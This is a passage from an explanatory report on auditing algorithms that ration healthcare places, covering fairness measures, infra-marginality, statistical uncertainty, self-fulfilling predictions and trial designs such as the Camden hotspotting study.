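The budget cut removed the 50 patients who scored between the two cut-offs. Of the 30 from A, 20 (67%) were in need, compared with 15 of the 20 from B (75%). So B's patients in this band were in need more often than A's, even though precision was equal in the two groups at both capacities.

The averages hid the difference because they also included the 50 highest scorers, 90% of whom are in need in each group. When there are 100 places, these patients fill 57% of A's places but only a third of B's. A larger share of B's places goes to patients in the lower band, which lowers B's average to 80%, the same as A's.

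Patients near the cut-off are more informative because small changes in the score can decide whether they get a place, while those at the top would get in under almost any version of it. If the clinic had 75 places, its cut-off would fall inside this band. At these rates, giving 12 of the band's places to B's patients instead of A's would reach nine people in need instead of eight. A higher rate of need in B just above the cut-off suggests that its patients have to be worse off to get the same score, which is the fault the Playbook's chart is meant to detect.

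Comparing average outcomes between groups can mislead, a problem statisticians call infra-marginality. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) illustrates it with a hypothetical bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, compared with 64% in the other. An auditor who compared these rates would conclude that the bank held the first group to a higher standard, when that group just has more very safe borrowers. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found that the same problem could make such comparisons misleading in records of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

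Gaebler and Goel's remedy is to conclude that a group faces a higher bar only if its members are selected less often and also succeed more often once selected. They proved that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of the applicants rises or falls steadily as the chance of success increases. The condition held approximately in their data on loans, law students, bail and police searches. They did not check it in healthcare, and it can fail when outcomes are harder to predict for one group than the other, as they often are for patients with sparse medical records.

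The test is quick, but it would miss the problem at the clinic. B has twice A's rate of need, yet the test flags nothing because B's selection rate is never below A's. An auditor can act on a positive result, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the allocation is fair.

When clinicians decide without a score, there is no visible cut-off, so the auditor has to estimate one. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for emergency visits at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The model assumes that clinicians judge each patient's risk of death, partly from signs that aren't recorded, and admit those above some threshold. The estimated threshold for intensive care was a 5.1% risk for women and 4.5% for men, so women had to be slightly sicker to be admitted. The model can't identify the cause of this difference, and the hospital's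 data include deaths only for patients it admitted.

The main weakness of a comparison near the cut-off is that it uses few patients. At the clinic, the eight-point gap between 67% and 75% has a 95% interval from about −17 to 34 points. Widening the band brings in more patients, but B's patients might then be in greater need simply because their scores are higher within the band. It is better to pool several years of data and compare the two lines on the Playbook's chart at the cut-off.

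### Why the measures conflict

A simple identity links three of the measures:

$$\text{coverage}_g=\text{precision}_g\times\frac{\text{selection rate}_g}{\text{rate of need}_g}$$

The rate of need is 15% in A and 30% in B, so with equal precision, coverage is equal only if B's selection rate is twice A's. With 100 places, B's selection rate was 1.7 times A's, so its coverage was slightly lower. With 50 places, the selection rates were the same, so B's coverage was half of A's. A manager who promises both equal selection rates and equal precision may not realize that this makes coverage unequal when rates of need differ.

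Suppose the manager gives up on equal selection rates and divides the 100 places 67 to 33. If precision stayed at 80%, coverage would be about 44% in both groups. But 2.0% of the people in A who are not in need would get a place, compared with 4.7% in B. A better model could remove this conflict only if it made no mistakes. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, from earlier research, that calibration within groups and equal error rates are compatible only if the groups have the same rate of the outcome or prediction is perfect.

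Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best predictor the data allow will usually perform differently in different groups. If it can use group membership, it is calibrated in each group. But risk is distributed differently in groups that live in different conditions, so a single cut-off identifies a different share of the sick people in each group. A gap between these shares therefore does not prove that a model is badly built. Their analysis assumes that everyone above the cut-off can have the intervention. When the number of places is fixed, any correction for one group also takes places from another.

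### Which measure to use

**Selection rates** can be calculated without outcome data, so errors in that data don't affect them. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, used 14 standard datasets to calculate how far flawed data could shift the common measures. Comparisons of selection rates were the most robust and comparisons of precision the most fragile. All 14 datasets had at least one of the flaws they studied, such as a poor proxy for the outcome or outcomes recorded only for people already selected. Selection rates are a sensible first check, and perhaps the only one when nobody can measure need. But allocating places to equalise selection rates ignores need. It would give B 20 of the clinic's 100 places, so at least two-thirds of B's people in need would go without.

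In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues raise the stronger objection that equal rates can harm every group. Their example is lung cancer screening, where a common rule is to scan people whose risk is above 2%. In the trial data they used, this rule would select 62% of White, 74% of Black, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants. To bring every group to 62%, doctors would have to scan Asian and Hispanic people with a risk as low as 1.2% and refuse Black people with a risk below about 2.6%. The first change exposes people to needless biopsies, and the second denies scans to people who would benefit. Equalising the share of cancers missed causes similar problems.

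This argument depends on the 2% line marking the point where a scan does more good than harm. A cut-off set by capacity doesn't mark such a point, and moving a place from one person to another harms the first to help the second. Policymakers then have to decide how much total benefit to give up for a more even distribution. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity in who gets kidneys, and ask only that they make this trade-off openly.

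**Precision** matters to whoever pays for the programme, because low precision means that many places go to people who don't need them. Infra-marginality makes precision a poor guide to fairness, however. The **false positive rate** matters most when selection is a burden, such as an investigation. A healthy person who gets a nurse's phone calls, by contrast, loses very little. The harm is to the person who needed that place and didn't get it, and it shows up as lower coverage.

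**Calibration** tests whether a score means the same thing in each group. If it doesn't, patients in one group have to be in greater need to get the same score. But a calibrated score can still omit useful information and exclude an entire group. Suppose the clinic knew only group B's average, 30%, and gave every patient in B that score. The score would be perfectly calibrated for B, but with a cut-off at 35%, none of B's patients would get a place.

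**Coverage of need** comes closest to answering a patient's question: "If I need this, what are my chances?" It should be the main figure for a scheme that aims to meet need, but it is only as good as the measure of need it uses. Enforcing equal coverage can also cause large losses when the score works badly for one group, and Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) proved in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that these losses have no upper limit.

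Suppose two groups of 1,000 each have 100 people in need, and there are 50 places. In the first group, good records mean that 80% of those selected are in need. In the second, the records are so thin that selection is no better than chance, so only 10% of those selected are in need. Giving all the places to the first group would reach 40 people in need. Reaching the same share of people in need in both groups would require about 44 places for the second group and 6 for the first, and would reach only about nine people in need in total.

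Bachmat and Livni Navon propose measuring the number of people in need found in each group as a share of the number the score would have found if that group had received every place. In this example, the score would have found 40 in the first group and 5 in the second. Equalising the shares gives each group 25 places and reaches 22 or 23 people in need in total. They proved that with two groups, the best allocation under this rule reaches at least half as many people in need as a ranking with no fairness rule.

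The drawback is that the rule takes the sparse records as given, so a hospital could reduce what it owes a group by never testing its members. In the visits studied in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), laboratory results were available within three hours for 84.9% of White patients' visits and 79.4% of Black patients'. That gap may have done little harm, since 97% of Black patients' visits that ended in intensive care or death had results. But an auditor who reports achievable coverage should also report ordinary coverage and ask what better records would cost.

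The auditor can use calibration near the cut-off to judge the score, and coverage to describe its effect on people. If the score is well calibrated near the cut-off but coverage is unequal, the groups differ in how need is distributed or in how well the score distinguishes patients with greater need from those with less. Better records, or a model that makes fuller use of them, may help the score distinguish patients. Reserving places for a group would help in either case, but that is a policy decision for the board.

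### Scarcity, accuracy and relative inequality

*The Accuracy Trap* presents a theory of what happens to selection rates as places become scarcer and rankings more accurate. In its model, each person has a true risk $Z$. Risks follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread but averages that differ by $\Delta$. The algorithm sees only a noisy score:

$$Y=\rho Z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

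Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\rho$ is the accuracy of the ranking, from 0 for a pure lottery to 1 for a perfect order. Everyone with a score above the cut-off $t$ gets a place. If $D$ is the higher-risk group's selection rate divided by the other group's, then when places are very scarce

$$\ln D\approx t\,\rho\,\Delta+\text{constant}$$

The ratio grows exponentially with scarcity, accuracy and the gap in average risk, and each factor increases the effect of the others. A more accurate ranking raises the ratio because it reduces the noise that gives some members of the lower-risk group a place by luck.

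One simulation assumed perfect accuracy and a gap of half a standard deviation between two groups. With places for 45% of people, the groups' selection rates were 55% and 35%, a ratio of about 1.6. With places for 5%, the rates were 7.4% and 2.6%, a ratio of 2.8. Scarcity therefore raised the ratio but shrank the difference from about 20 percentage points to 5. By the model's formulas, halving the accuracy at the 5% capacity would lower the ratio to about 1.7. The researchers prefer the ratio because everyone's chance is small under rationing, but a board should see both measures.

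The same pattern appeared in American cancer records. Researchers trained a model to predict death from breast cancer within five years, then simulated giving places to the patients at highest risk. With places for 45% of patients, the model selected 59% of Black and 43% of White patients. With places for 5%, it selected 8.8% and 4.5%. In data on 583 families in Toronto's child welfare system, the ratio between groups' selection rates also grew as places became scarcer, though less smoothly.

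The law depends on risks being equally spread in both groups. They are not at the invented clinic, where the ratio of B's selection rate to A's falls from 1.7 to 1 when capacity halves. The researchers also used the same accuracy for both groups and varied it only by adding noise to finished scores. A real improvement, such as better records for one group, could also change $\Delta$, which is fixed in the theory.

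A bigger difficulty is that the auditor has to find out whether the gap in scores reflects a gap in need before calling the growing ratio a harm. In the cancer data, 10.7% of Black patients and 5.5% of White patients died of the disease within five years. When places were scarcest, the model selected Black patients about twice as often as White patients, and they were about twice as likely to die. That is roughly what a programme for the patients at highest risk should do. Adding noise would have made the selection rates more equal by giving places to people at lower risk. The growing ratio is harmful when $\Delta$ comes from label bias, which greater accuracy does not remove.

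The researchers recommend that agencies stress-test the ratio by reporting it across a range of capacities and accuracies. Varying the capacity is worth doing in every audit, since anyone with the scores can do it in an afternoon. Adding coverage to the report would have exposed the clinic's problem before the budget cut. The researchers also suggest grouping patients into bands of equal priority and drawing lots within each band. This is reasonable when patients' scores are too close to distinguish, but with wide bands, sicker patients would lose places to healthier ones to improve the ratio.

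### Small numbers and missing data

The clinic's coverage gap with 100 places was 6.7 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

$$(c_A-c_B)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{c_A(1-c_A)}{n_A}+\frac{c_B(1-c_B)}{n_B}}$$

where $c$ is each group's coverage and $n$ its number of people in need. The result runs from about −9 to 22 points. B's patients could be much worse off than A's or somewhat better off, and the data can't settle which. A clinic with 1,000 patients sounds large enough for an audit, but this calculation depends heavily on the 60 people in need in B. If the true gap were 6.7 points, the auditor would need about 11 times as many patients for an 80% chance of detecting it.

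With 50 places, the gap was 15 points, with an interval from about 3 to 27, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The formula is approximate because patients compete for the same places. A more careful auditor would use a bootstrap, drawing thousands of new patient lists at random from the original and ranking the patients afresh in each one. Either way, the report should give the interval.

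Missing group labels add another kind of uncertainty, which a larger sample does not reduce. Suppose 18 of the clinic's 180 people in need have no recorded group, and eight of those 18 got a place. Among the rest, coverage is 51 of 110 in A and 21 of 52 in B, so A is ahead by six points. If the eight with places all belong to A and the ten without all belong to B, A is ahead by 16 points. If the reverse is true, B is ahead by six. Both extremes are unlikely, but with a tenth of the labels missing, we can't be sure which group has higher coverage. Asking those 18 people which group they belong to would help more than any statistical adjustment.

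Information on need is often the scarcest, because a clinician has to read each patient's notes to verify it. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) describes a way to make better use of a small verified sample. Within each group, the auditor uses the verified patients to model how need relates to the score and to other factors such as age and insurance. The auditor then uses the model to estimate the chance of need for everyone else, and calculates the measures from these estimates.

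Gao and Gronsbell tried the method on a tool that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries. Clinicians had verified 872 patients but not another 28,766. Compared with using only the verified patients, the method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%. This makes the intervals about a quarter narrower, or gives the same precision with 43.5% fewer verified patients. The difference between the groups was not significant with either approach.

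In one of Gao and Gronsbell's simulations, an older statistical method relied on a false assumption, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With more verified patients, they contained it even less often, because they narrowed around the wrong value. Gao and Gronsbell's own method avoids this problem, but it requires clinicians to verify a random sample of patients, either overall or within each group. Care programmes usually have verified information on the people they enrolled, who are not a random sample, so the auditor should draw a new random sample from the whole pool, including patients with low scores.

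### Errors that cancel out in averages

A score can be right on average for a group and still be badly wrong for particular kinds of patient. Modenesi and colleagues developed an audit to find such errors in "pockets", sets of patients who are similar in the features that predict the outcome.

The auditor first sets aside part of the data to find the pockets. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, learns to predict the outcome from these records. Each tree sorts patients into end branches, and two patients count as similar if many trees put them in the same one. A second set of pockets comes from a simpler linear model, which is better at finding errors that follow one strong predictor. Neither uses race, sex or the audited score's mistakes to form the pockets. The auditor then fixes them and measures the score's errors on patients who played no part in creating them:

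$$\mu_c=\mathbb{E}[f-Y\mid c]\qquad \delta_c=\mathbb{E}[f-Y\mid c,\ \text{group 1}]-\mathbb{E}[f-Y\mid c,\ \text{group 2}]$$

$f$ is the prediction and $Y$ is the outcome. $\mu_c$ is the average error in pocket $c$, and $\delta_c$ is the difference in average error between two groups in that pocket. The intervals account for the number of pockets tested.

Modenesi and colleagues applied the method to the synthetic version of the care-management data, after converting the cost-based score into a prediction of each patient's number of chronic conditions. On average, the score predicted 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the true figure of 1.36. But in a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of all patients, it predicted 0.78 too few conditions per patient. In the four healthier pockets, it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many. For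 the sickest 3%, the people most important for a care programme to find, it predicted 4.3 conditions when they had 7.7.

The pockets also help explain why the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. The score was too low for both groups in the high-blood-pressure pocket, which held 49% of Black patients' records, compared with 33% of White patients'. Within that pocket, it still underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more. Raising every score in the pocket by the same amount would address the effect of Black patients' larger share of records there, but not the gap within the pocket. A model trained to predict illness instead of cost had no detectable error or racial gap in any pocket, though a small racial gap of 0.13 remained overall.

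An audit of race alone would have missed a difference between women and men. A model that Modenesi and colleagues trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and did so in every subgroup of the main dataset.

The other main test was of APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care and that hospitals use to compare their results. In 20,923 stays at 40 American hospitals, it predicted 11.0% mortality, and 8.1% of patients died. The overestimate varied between patients, which can change how they rank, whereas an equal overestimate would not. In a low-risk pocket holding half of the stays, the score predicted 5.4% mortality, and actual mortality was 2.4%. In a moderate-risk pocket, it predicted 5.7%, and actual mortality was 5.4%. A hospital that rationed beds by this score would treat patients in the two pockets as almost equally urgent, although those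 in the moderate-risk pocket were more than twice as likely to die.

The researchers added this analysis after looking at the data, so it is exploratory. They also found an overestimate among mostly ventilated patients (21.2% predicted, 16.9% observed). The low-risk result would pass the stricter test that their simulations suggest for patients grouped within hospitals, but this overestimate would not.

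The method needs a lot of data. For a yes-or-no outcome, each group in a pocket must have at least 100 patients, with at least 10 expected to have the outcome and 10 expected not to. If the patients come from several hospitals, there must be at least 15 hospitals, and none may supply more than a fifth of the patients. Modenesi and colleagues could not compare Hispanic and White patients in intensive care because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in too few hospitals. The invented clinic would have too few patients to use the method. If it set aside 30% of them for testing, about 60 would be from group B, which is not enough for even one pocket. A clinic of that size would have to pool its records with others that use the same score, or ask the vendor to run the audit across all its customers.

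## Testing whether the people selected benefit most

The comparisons between groups so far have used need as the standard. Joan Pratt's network wants to give its places to the patients a nurse can keep well, and an algorithm could identify need equally well in every group without selecting those patients. An auditor can check whether the patients who benefit most are ranked first, but only for sets of patients, because nobody can observe how the same patient would fare both with and without a place.

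### High risk and large benefit

Suppose the network has 100 places to fill and two types of patient to choose from, with 100 patients of each type.

| | Type P | Type Q |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of admission without the programme | 60% | 30% |
| Risk of admission with the programme | 55% | 15% |
| Admissions that 100 places would prevent | 5 | 15 |

Type P patients might have advanced lung disease that a nurse can do little about, while type Q patients might mix up their tablets. A risk score ranks P first, so the network enrols the P patients. That year 55 of them go into hospital, compared with 30 of the Q patients, who had no help. The score looks right to a manager reading the records, because the patients it ranked first were admitted most often. Enrolling the Q patients would have cut their admission rate to 15%, which would expose the mistake, but the records don't include that figure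 because no Q patient had a place.

If the goal is benefit, the ranking should follow the average effect of a place on patients with the same inputs:

$$\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X=x]$$

$Y(0)$ is a patient's outcome without a place, $Y(1)$ is the outcome with one, and $X$ is the set of inputs. With admission as the outcome, $\tau$ is 5 percentage points for P and 15 for Q. A risk model estimates only $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X]$, the expected outcome without a place given the inputs.

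Operators have practical reasons to rank patients by risk: they can fit a risk model to ordinary records from before the programme began, and it seems plausible that the people at highest risk would also benefit most. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested that assumption on five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training, liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes. In most of the trials, people at higher risk of a bad outcome tended to benefit more, but in the job-training trial risk and benefit were almost unrelated. The estimates were very uncertain in all five. Ranking by risk is therefore probably better than choosing at random in most settings, but that is a low standard for a programme with 300 places and 10,000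 patients.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

The records can be even more misleading when a scheme gives a scarce treatment to the patients with the best outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore stops treating the patients it could have helped, they die sooner, and the model appears to separate long survivors from short ones better than before.

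*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and this excludes stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure. Their survival may get worse because they never receive ECMO. If the machines improve, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now benefit.

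Vendors often monitor a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't, with ties counted as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in the AUC means in a simple setting, where a single yes-or-no feature divides the patients and the old policy was the same for everybody. If everyone used to get the treatment and now only those with a good outlook do, a rise in the AUC means that the new policy did harm. If nobody used to get it and now the high-risk patients do, a fall in the AUC means that the new policy helped.

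The network is in the second position. The AUC for the 200 patients is 0.65 before the programme and falls to 0.63 after the P patients get their places, because the programme has prevented some of the admissions that the model predicted. A monitoring report would probably record this as a decline in performance. The fall shows that the programme helped the P patients, but it does not show that the Q patients would have gained three times as much.

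Calibration has the same problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before launch and after people start using it to decide on treatment, using it has not changed outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or treatment had no effect on the patients whose treatment changed. The P patients had a predicted risk of 60% and an actual rate of 55%, and the gap is the programme's effect. An auditor checking a risk model's calibration should therefore use records from before the launch, or find patients who went without a place for reasons unrelated to their risk.

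The proofs don't cover scores with many inputs, or earlier policies that already varied between patients, as most did. But they do show that good accuracy after launch is no evidence of benefit. The researchers recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares all of their patients with all the patients of clinicians without access.

### What a trial found in Camden

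A randomised trial assigns places in a programme at random. The people with and without places are then alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so the difference in their later health estimates the programme's effect. The trial can still fail if it is too small, if many people drop out, or if those without a place find similar help elsewhere.

The best-known trial of a care-management programme took place in Camden, a poor city in New Jersey. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers searched daily hospital data for "superutilizers", people with repeated admissions, several chronic conditions and problems such as homelessness or addiction. They were less than 0.5% of the city's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home after discharge, went with them to appointments and helped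 them apply for benefits. The programme had attracted national press coverage and federal money to copy it elsewhere.

*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or usual care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the usual-care group were readmitted. After adjustment, the readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in the programme group (95% confidence interval 6.0 lower to 7.6 higher).

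The share of programme patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but admissions fell by a similar amount in the group that got usual care. A before-and-after comparison alone would therefore have overstated the programme's effect. The programme recruited people when they were at their worst, and such people tend to get better or at least return to their usual state, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The result also depended heavily on the starting point. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the same patients' admissions had risen by 29 points.

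Any allocation algorithm that selects patients for their recent crises will produce the same illusion of benefit. Joan had two unplanned admissions in the six months before her network scored her, and she would probably have had fewer in the next six months even if no nurse had phoned her.

The trial doesn't prove that the programme was useless. It could reliably detect only a fall of about 9.6 points or more, so it could have missed a small benefit. Only 28% of patients had both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, which were the programme's targets. Other care programmes were also starting in Camden at the time, so usual care was improving. The programme also raised the share of patients receiving food assistance by 4.6 points.

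*Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) found fewer readmissions among patients who participated more in the programme. The team that carried out this reanalysis included Coalition staff. Its finding is weaker evidence than the trial's main result because the offer of help was randomised, but patients' own circumstances affected how much of it they used. A patient with a phone and a stable address is easier to visit and may also be easier to keep out of hospital.

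The Camden result gives auditors a reason to check whether a service works before they check how it ranks patients. If a service doesn't improve its intended outcome, a fairer or more accurate ranking won't change that. Likewise, correcting the score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited would improve health only if a place in the programme helps.

However, the trial provided little evidence about Camden's selection rule. Everyone enrolled had already met the rule, so the trial did not test whether people with fewer admissions would have benefited more. The estimated effect was close to zero both for patients with two admissions in the previous year and for those with three or more, but the researchers warn that the trial was too small to compare subgroups.

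### Testing the order itself

To test a ranking, a trial has to include people whom the ranking would turn away. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, explain how to use such a trial. The auditor ranks the participants by the score, takes those in the top fraction $u$, and compares the effect of the treatment in that fraction with the effect in everybody:

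$$\text{TOC}(u)=\mathbb{E}[\text{benefit}\mid \text{top } u \text{ of the ranking}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{benefit}]$$

TOC stands for "targeting operator characteristic". If the score is unrelated to benefit, the TOC is zero at every $u$. In the network's example, the average benefit is 10 points across both types but 5 points in the half with the highest risk scores, so TOC(0.5) is −5 points. Choosing the 100 people at random would have prevented 10 admissions, twice as many as the risk score did.

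An auditor with a fixed number of places can calculate the figure at that capacity alone. If capacity is likely to change, averaging over all values of $u$ gives a single number for the whole ranking. The method works however the score was built, so the same trial can compare a risk model, a model of benefit and a committee's points system. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried it on two large trials of blood-pressure treatment and found no significant evidence that some patients gained more than others, but they did find such differences in a large advertising trial.

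The obstacle is getting a large enough sample. The network would need about 750 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the programme's average effect of 10 points. For the same chance of detecting that Q gains 10 points more than P, it would need about 2,600 patients, half of them with places. At 300 places a year, that would take more than four years, and real differences in benefit are usually less clear-cut.

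Sharma and Wilder had the same problem. They trained models on the data from each of their five trials to predict who would benefit. Ranking people by predicted benefit clearly beat ranking them by risk only in the trial of small classes. The researchers then imitated a much better predictor by letting the model use part of what had later happened to people, and ranking by benefit won in all five trials. Programmes don't have that information when they select people, so the size of those gains doesn't predict what they would achieve in practice. But the result suggests that better data would be worth paying for.

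The same simulation also considered policymakers who care more about people at high risk. Where ranking by benefit worked at all, ranking by risk was usually better only if policymakers valued a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as an equal gain to someone at the 25th. Some people do give those at high risk that much priority, or think that the worst-off should come first however little they gain. But a network can't appeal to those views if it ranks by risk because it assumes that people at higher risk benefit more.

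### Lotteries and cut-offs

A scheme can get some of the value of a trial from its ordinary operations by allocating some places by lottery. Suppose Joan's network gives its first 200 places to the 200 highest scorers, then draws lots for the other 100 places among the patients ranked 201 to 500, so that winners and losers differ only by luck. Oregon held a similar lottery in 2008, when about 90,000 people signed up for about 10,000 Medicaid openings, and researchers used it to study the effects of insurance.

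This test assumes that the draw was honest and that the auditor can follow everyone afterwards, including winners who never took up their place. The auditor should compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, because winners who accept may be healthier or better organised than those who don't. With one year of the network's draw, the auditor could reliably detect a fall in a 34% admission rate only if it was at least about 16 percentage points. With five years, the auditor could detect a fall of about 7 points.

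The draw measures the benefit for people in the middle of the list but not for the first 200. If the network also held back a few places for a draw among lower scorers, it could compare the benefit at two levels of the ranking. A larger benefit among the lower scorers would mean that the ranking is wrong for this goal.

If the operator refuses to draw lots, the cut-off may provide a substitute. Patients just above it and just below it have almost the same score, yet only the first group gets an offer. The design, known as regression discontinuity, estimates the effect as the jump in outcomes at the cut-off $c$:

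$$\tau(c)=\lim_{r\uparrow c}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=r]-\lim_{r\downarrow c}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=r]$$

$R$ is the score, and the first term is the admission rate just below the cut-off, where patients get no offer. The nurses in Joan's network made offers down to the 352nd name, and 300 people (85%) accepted. If the admission rate is 6 points lower just above the cut-off than just below it, the offer reduced admissions among those who accepted by about 7 points (6 ÷ 0.85), assuming it had no effect on people who declined.

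This works only if nothing else changes at the same score. It fails if a doctor can raise a favoured patient's score above the cut-off by adding a diagnosis, or if another service uses the same cut-off. An abrupt jump in the number of patients just above the cut-off is a sign that doctors are adjusting scores, and an auditor can check for it in minutes.

The result also applies only to patients at the cut-off. It helps in deciding whether to add places, since the next people in line would get them. If the cut-off has moved, the auditor can also test the ranking by comparing the benefit at several scores.

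In the Transitions Program at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, case managers phone patients for 30 days after they leave hospital. Patients get the calls if a model estimates, on the morning of discharge, that their risk of dying or of an unplanned readmission within 30 days is at or above a fixed cut-off of 25%. Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, report an earlier analysis that combined a comparison around the cut-off with changes over time. The programme was associated with about 1,200 fewer readmissions and 300 fewer deaths a year. It also seemed somewhat less effective for the patients at highest risk, which would make ranking patients by risk wasteful.

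### Estimating a new policy from old records

Marafino and colleagues then asked what would happen if Kaiser chose patients by expected benefit. They used records of about 1.5 million eligible hospital stays at 21 hospitals from 2010 to 2018, before and after the programme began. Their method, a causal forest, sorts patients into small sets with similar inputs and, within each set, compares those who had the programme with those who didn't. It chooses the sets to make the effects differ as much as possible between them, then estimates the effects on separate records to avoid counting chance patterns as real effects. The results suggested that choosing by benefit could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions a year as choosing by risk.

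That figure depends on two assumptions. One is that patients with the same recorded inputs were alike in every other way that affects readmission. The other, called overlap, is that for every kind of patient, some had the programme and some didn't. The second assumption is doubtful under Kaiser's rule because patients with a predicted risk below 25% got usual care both before and after the launch. Any estimate of what the calls would do for them has to be extrapolated from patients at higher risk. An auditor should also check that both policies in such a comparison use the same number of places, since phoning more people could prevent more readmissions under almost any ranking.

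When chance or varied judgement has given similar patients different decisions, the auditor can estimate the results of a policy that nobody has tried. Sharma and Wilder use a standard formula for this, called doubly robust:

$$\chi_i(a)=\hat\mu(X_i,a)+\frac{\mathbf{1}[W_i=a]\,\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,a)\big)}{\Pr(W_i=a\mid X_i)}$$

Here $a$ is a decision, $W_i$ is the decision patient $i$ actually got, $Y_i$ is the outcome, and $\hat\mu$ is a model's prediction of the outcome under decision $a$. $\mathbf{1}[W_i=a]$ is 1 if the patient got that decision and 0 otherwise. Suppose Joan has a 50% chance of winning a place in a draw, and loses. The model predicted a 32% chance that she would have three or more admissions without a place, and she has them. Her value for "no place" is 0.32 + 0.68 ÷ 0.5, or 1.68. Her value for "place" is the model's prediction, because she didn't get a place. A value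 of 1.68 can't be one person's risk, but such errors balance out over many patients. To evaluate a new policy, the auditor averages each patient's value for the decision that the policy would make.

"Doubly robust" means that the average is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the estimated chance of a place is correct. The method does not correct for unrecorded differences between patients. If nurses tended to enrol patients who sounded willing on the phone and nobody recorded that, both models would be wrong. The formula also cannot be used for patients whose chance of a place was zero, because none of them were enrolled. In the P and Q example, no statistical method could recover Q's 15% from the network's records.

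Before relying on such an estimate, the auditor should count how many people with and without places are in the records at each score level. If either group has no one in some range of scores, the report should make no claim about benefit in that range.

### Introducing the algorithm in stages

Health systems rarely introduce a new tool everywhere at once. If they randomize the order in which sites start, the sites still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, suits allocation because every site eventually gets the tool.

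Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, used the design in south Wales. The tool, PRISM, estimated each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the coming year so that family doctors could offer extra care to those at high risk. Thirty-two practices with about 230,000 patients received the tool in random order. Emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department visits by 3% and outpatient visits by 5%. The health service's costs rose by £76 per patient, and the researchers found no evidence of benefit to patients or the health service overall.

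PRISM was meant to prevent admissions, but it unexpectedly increased them. Perhaps doctors found more illness because they looked harder for it. The practices logged in only about eight times each, mostly to print lists they needed for a separate payment scheme, so the trial tested a ranking that staff hardly used. The results for the patients at highest risk are also less clear than the overall result. With PRISM, their emergency admissions were slightly lower on the original scale but higher on the logarithmic scale that the researchers preferred, which gives less weight to a few patients with very many admissions. In a survey, patients at higher risk reported better physical health once their practice had the tool.

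The design relies on separating the tool's effect from whatever else changed over those months. Randomizing the order in which sites start helps. When managers choose the order, the most eager sites usually go first, which weakens the comparison. The comparison is weaker still when every site starts on the same day, as with the kidney waiting-time correction, because the analyst then has only an interrupted time series.

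A staggered launch compares the whole package of ranking, training and service with what staff did before, so it can't distinguish a bad ranking from a good one that nobody follows. To test the ranking itself, the sites could all run the same service and switch from a risk list to a benefit list in random sequence. Staggered launches are still used to test services of this kind. *Hotspotters Project* is the protocol of a newer stepped-wedge trial of 12 months of personalised care for people who use a lot of acute care.

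### REACH VET

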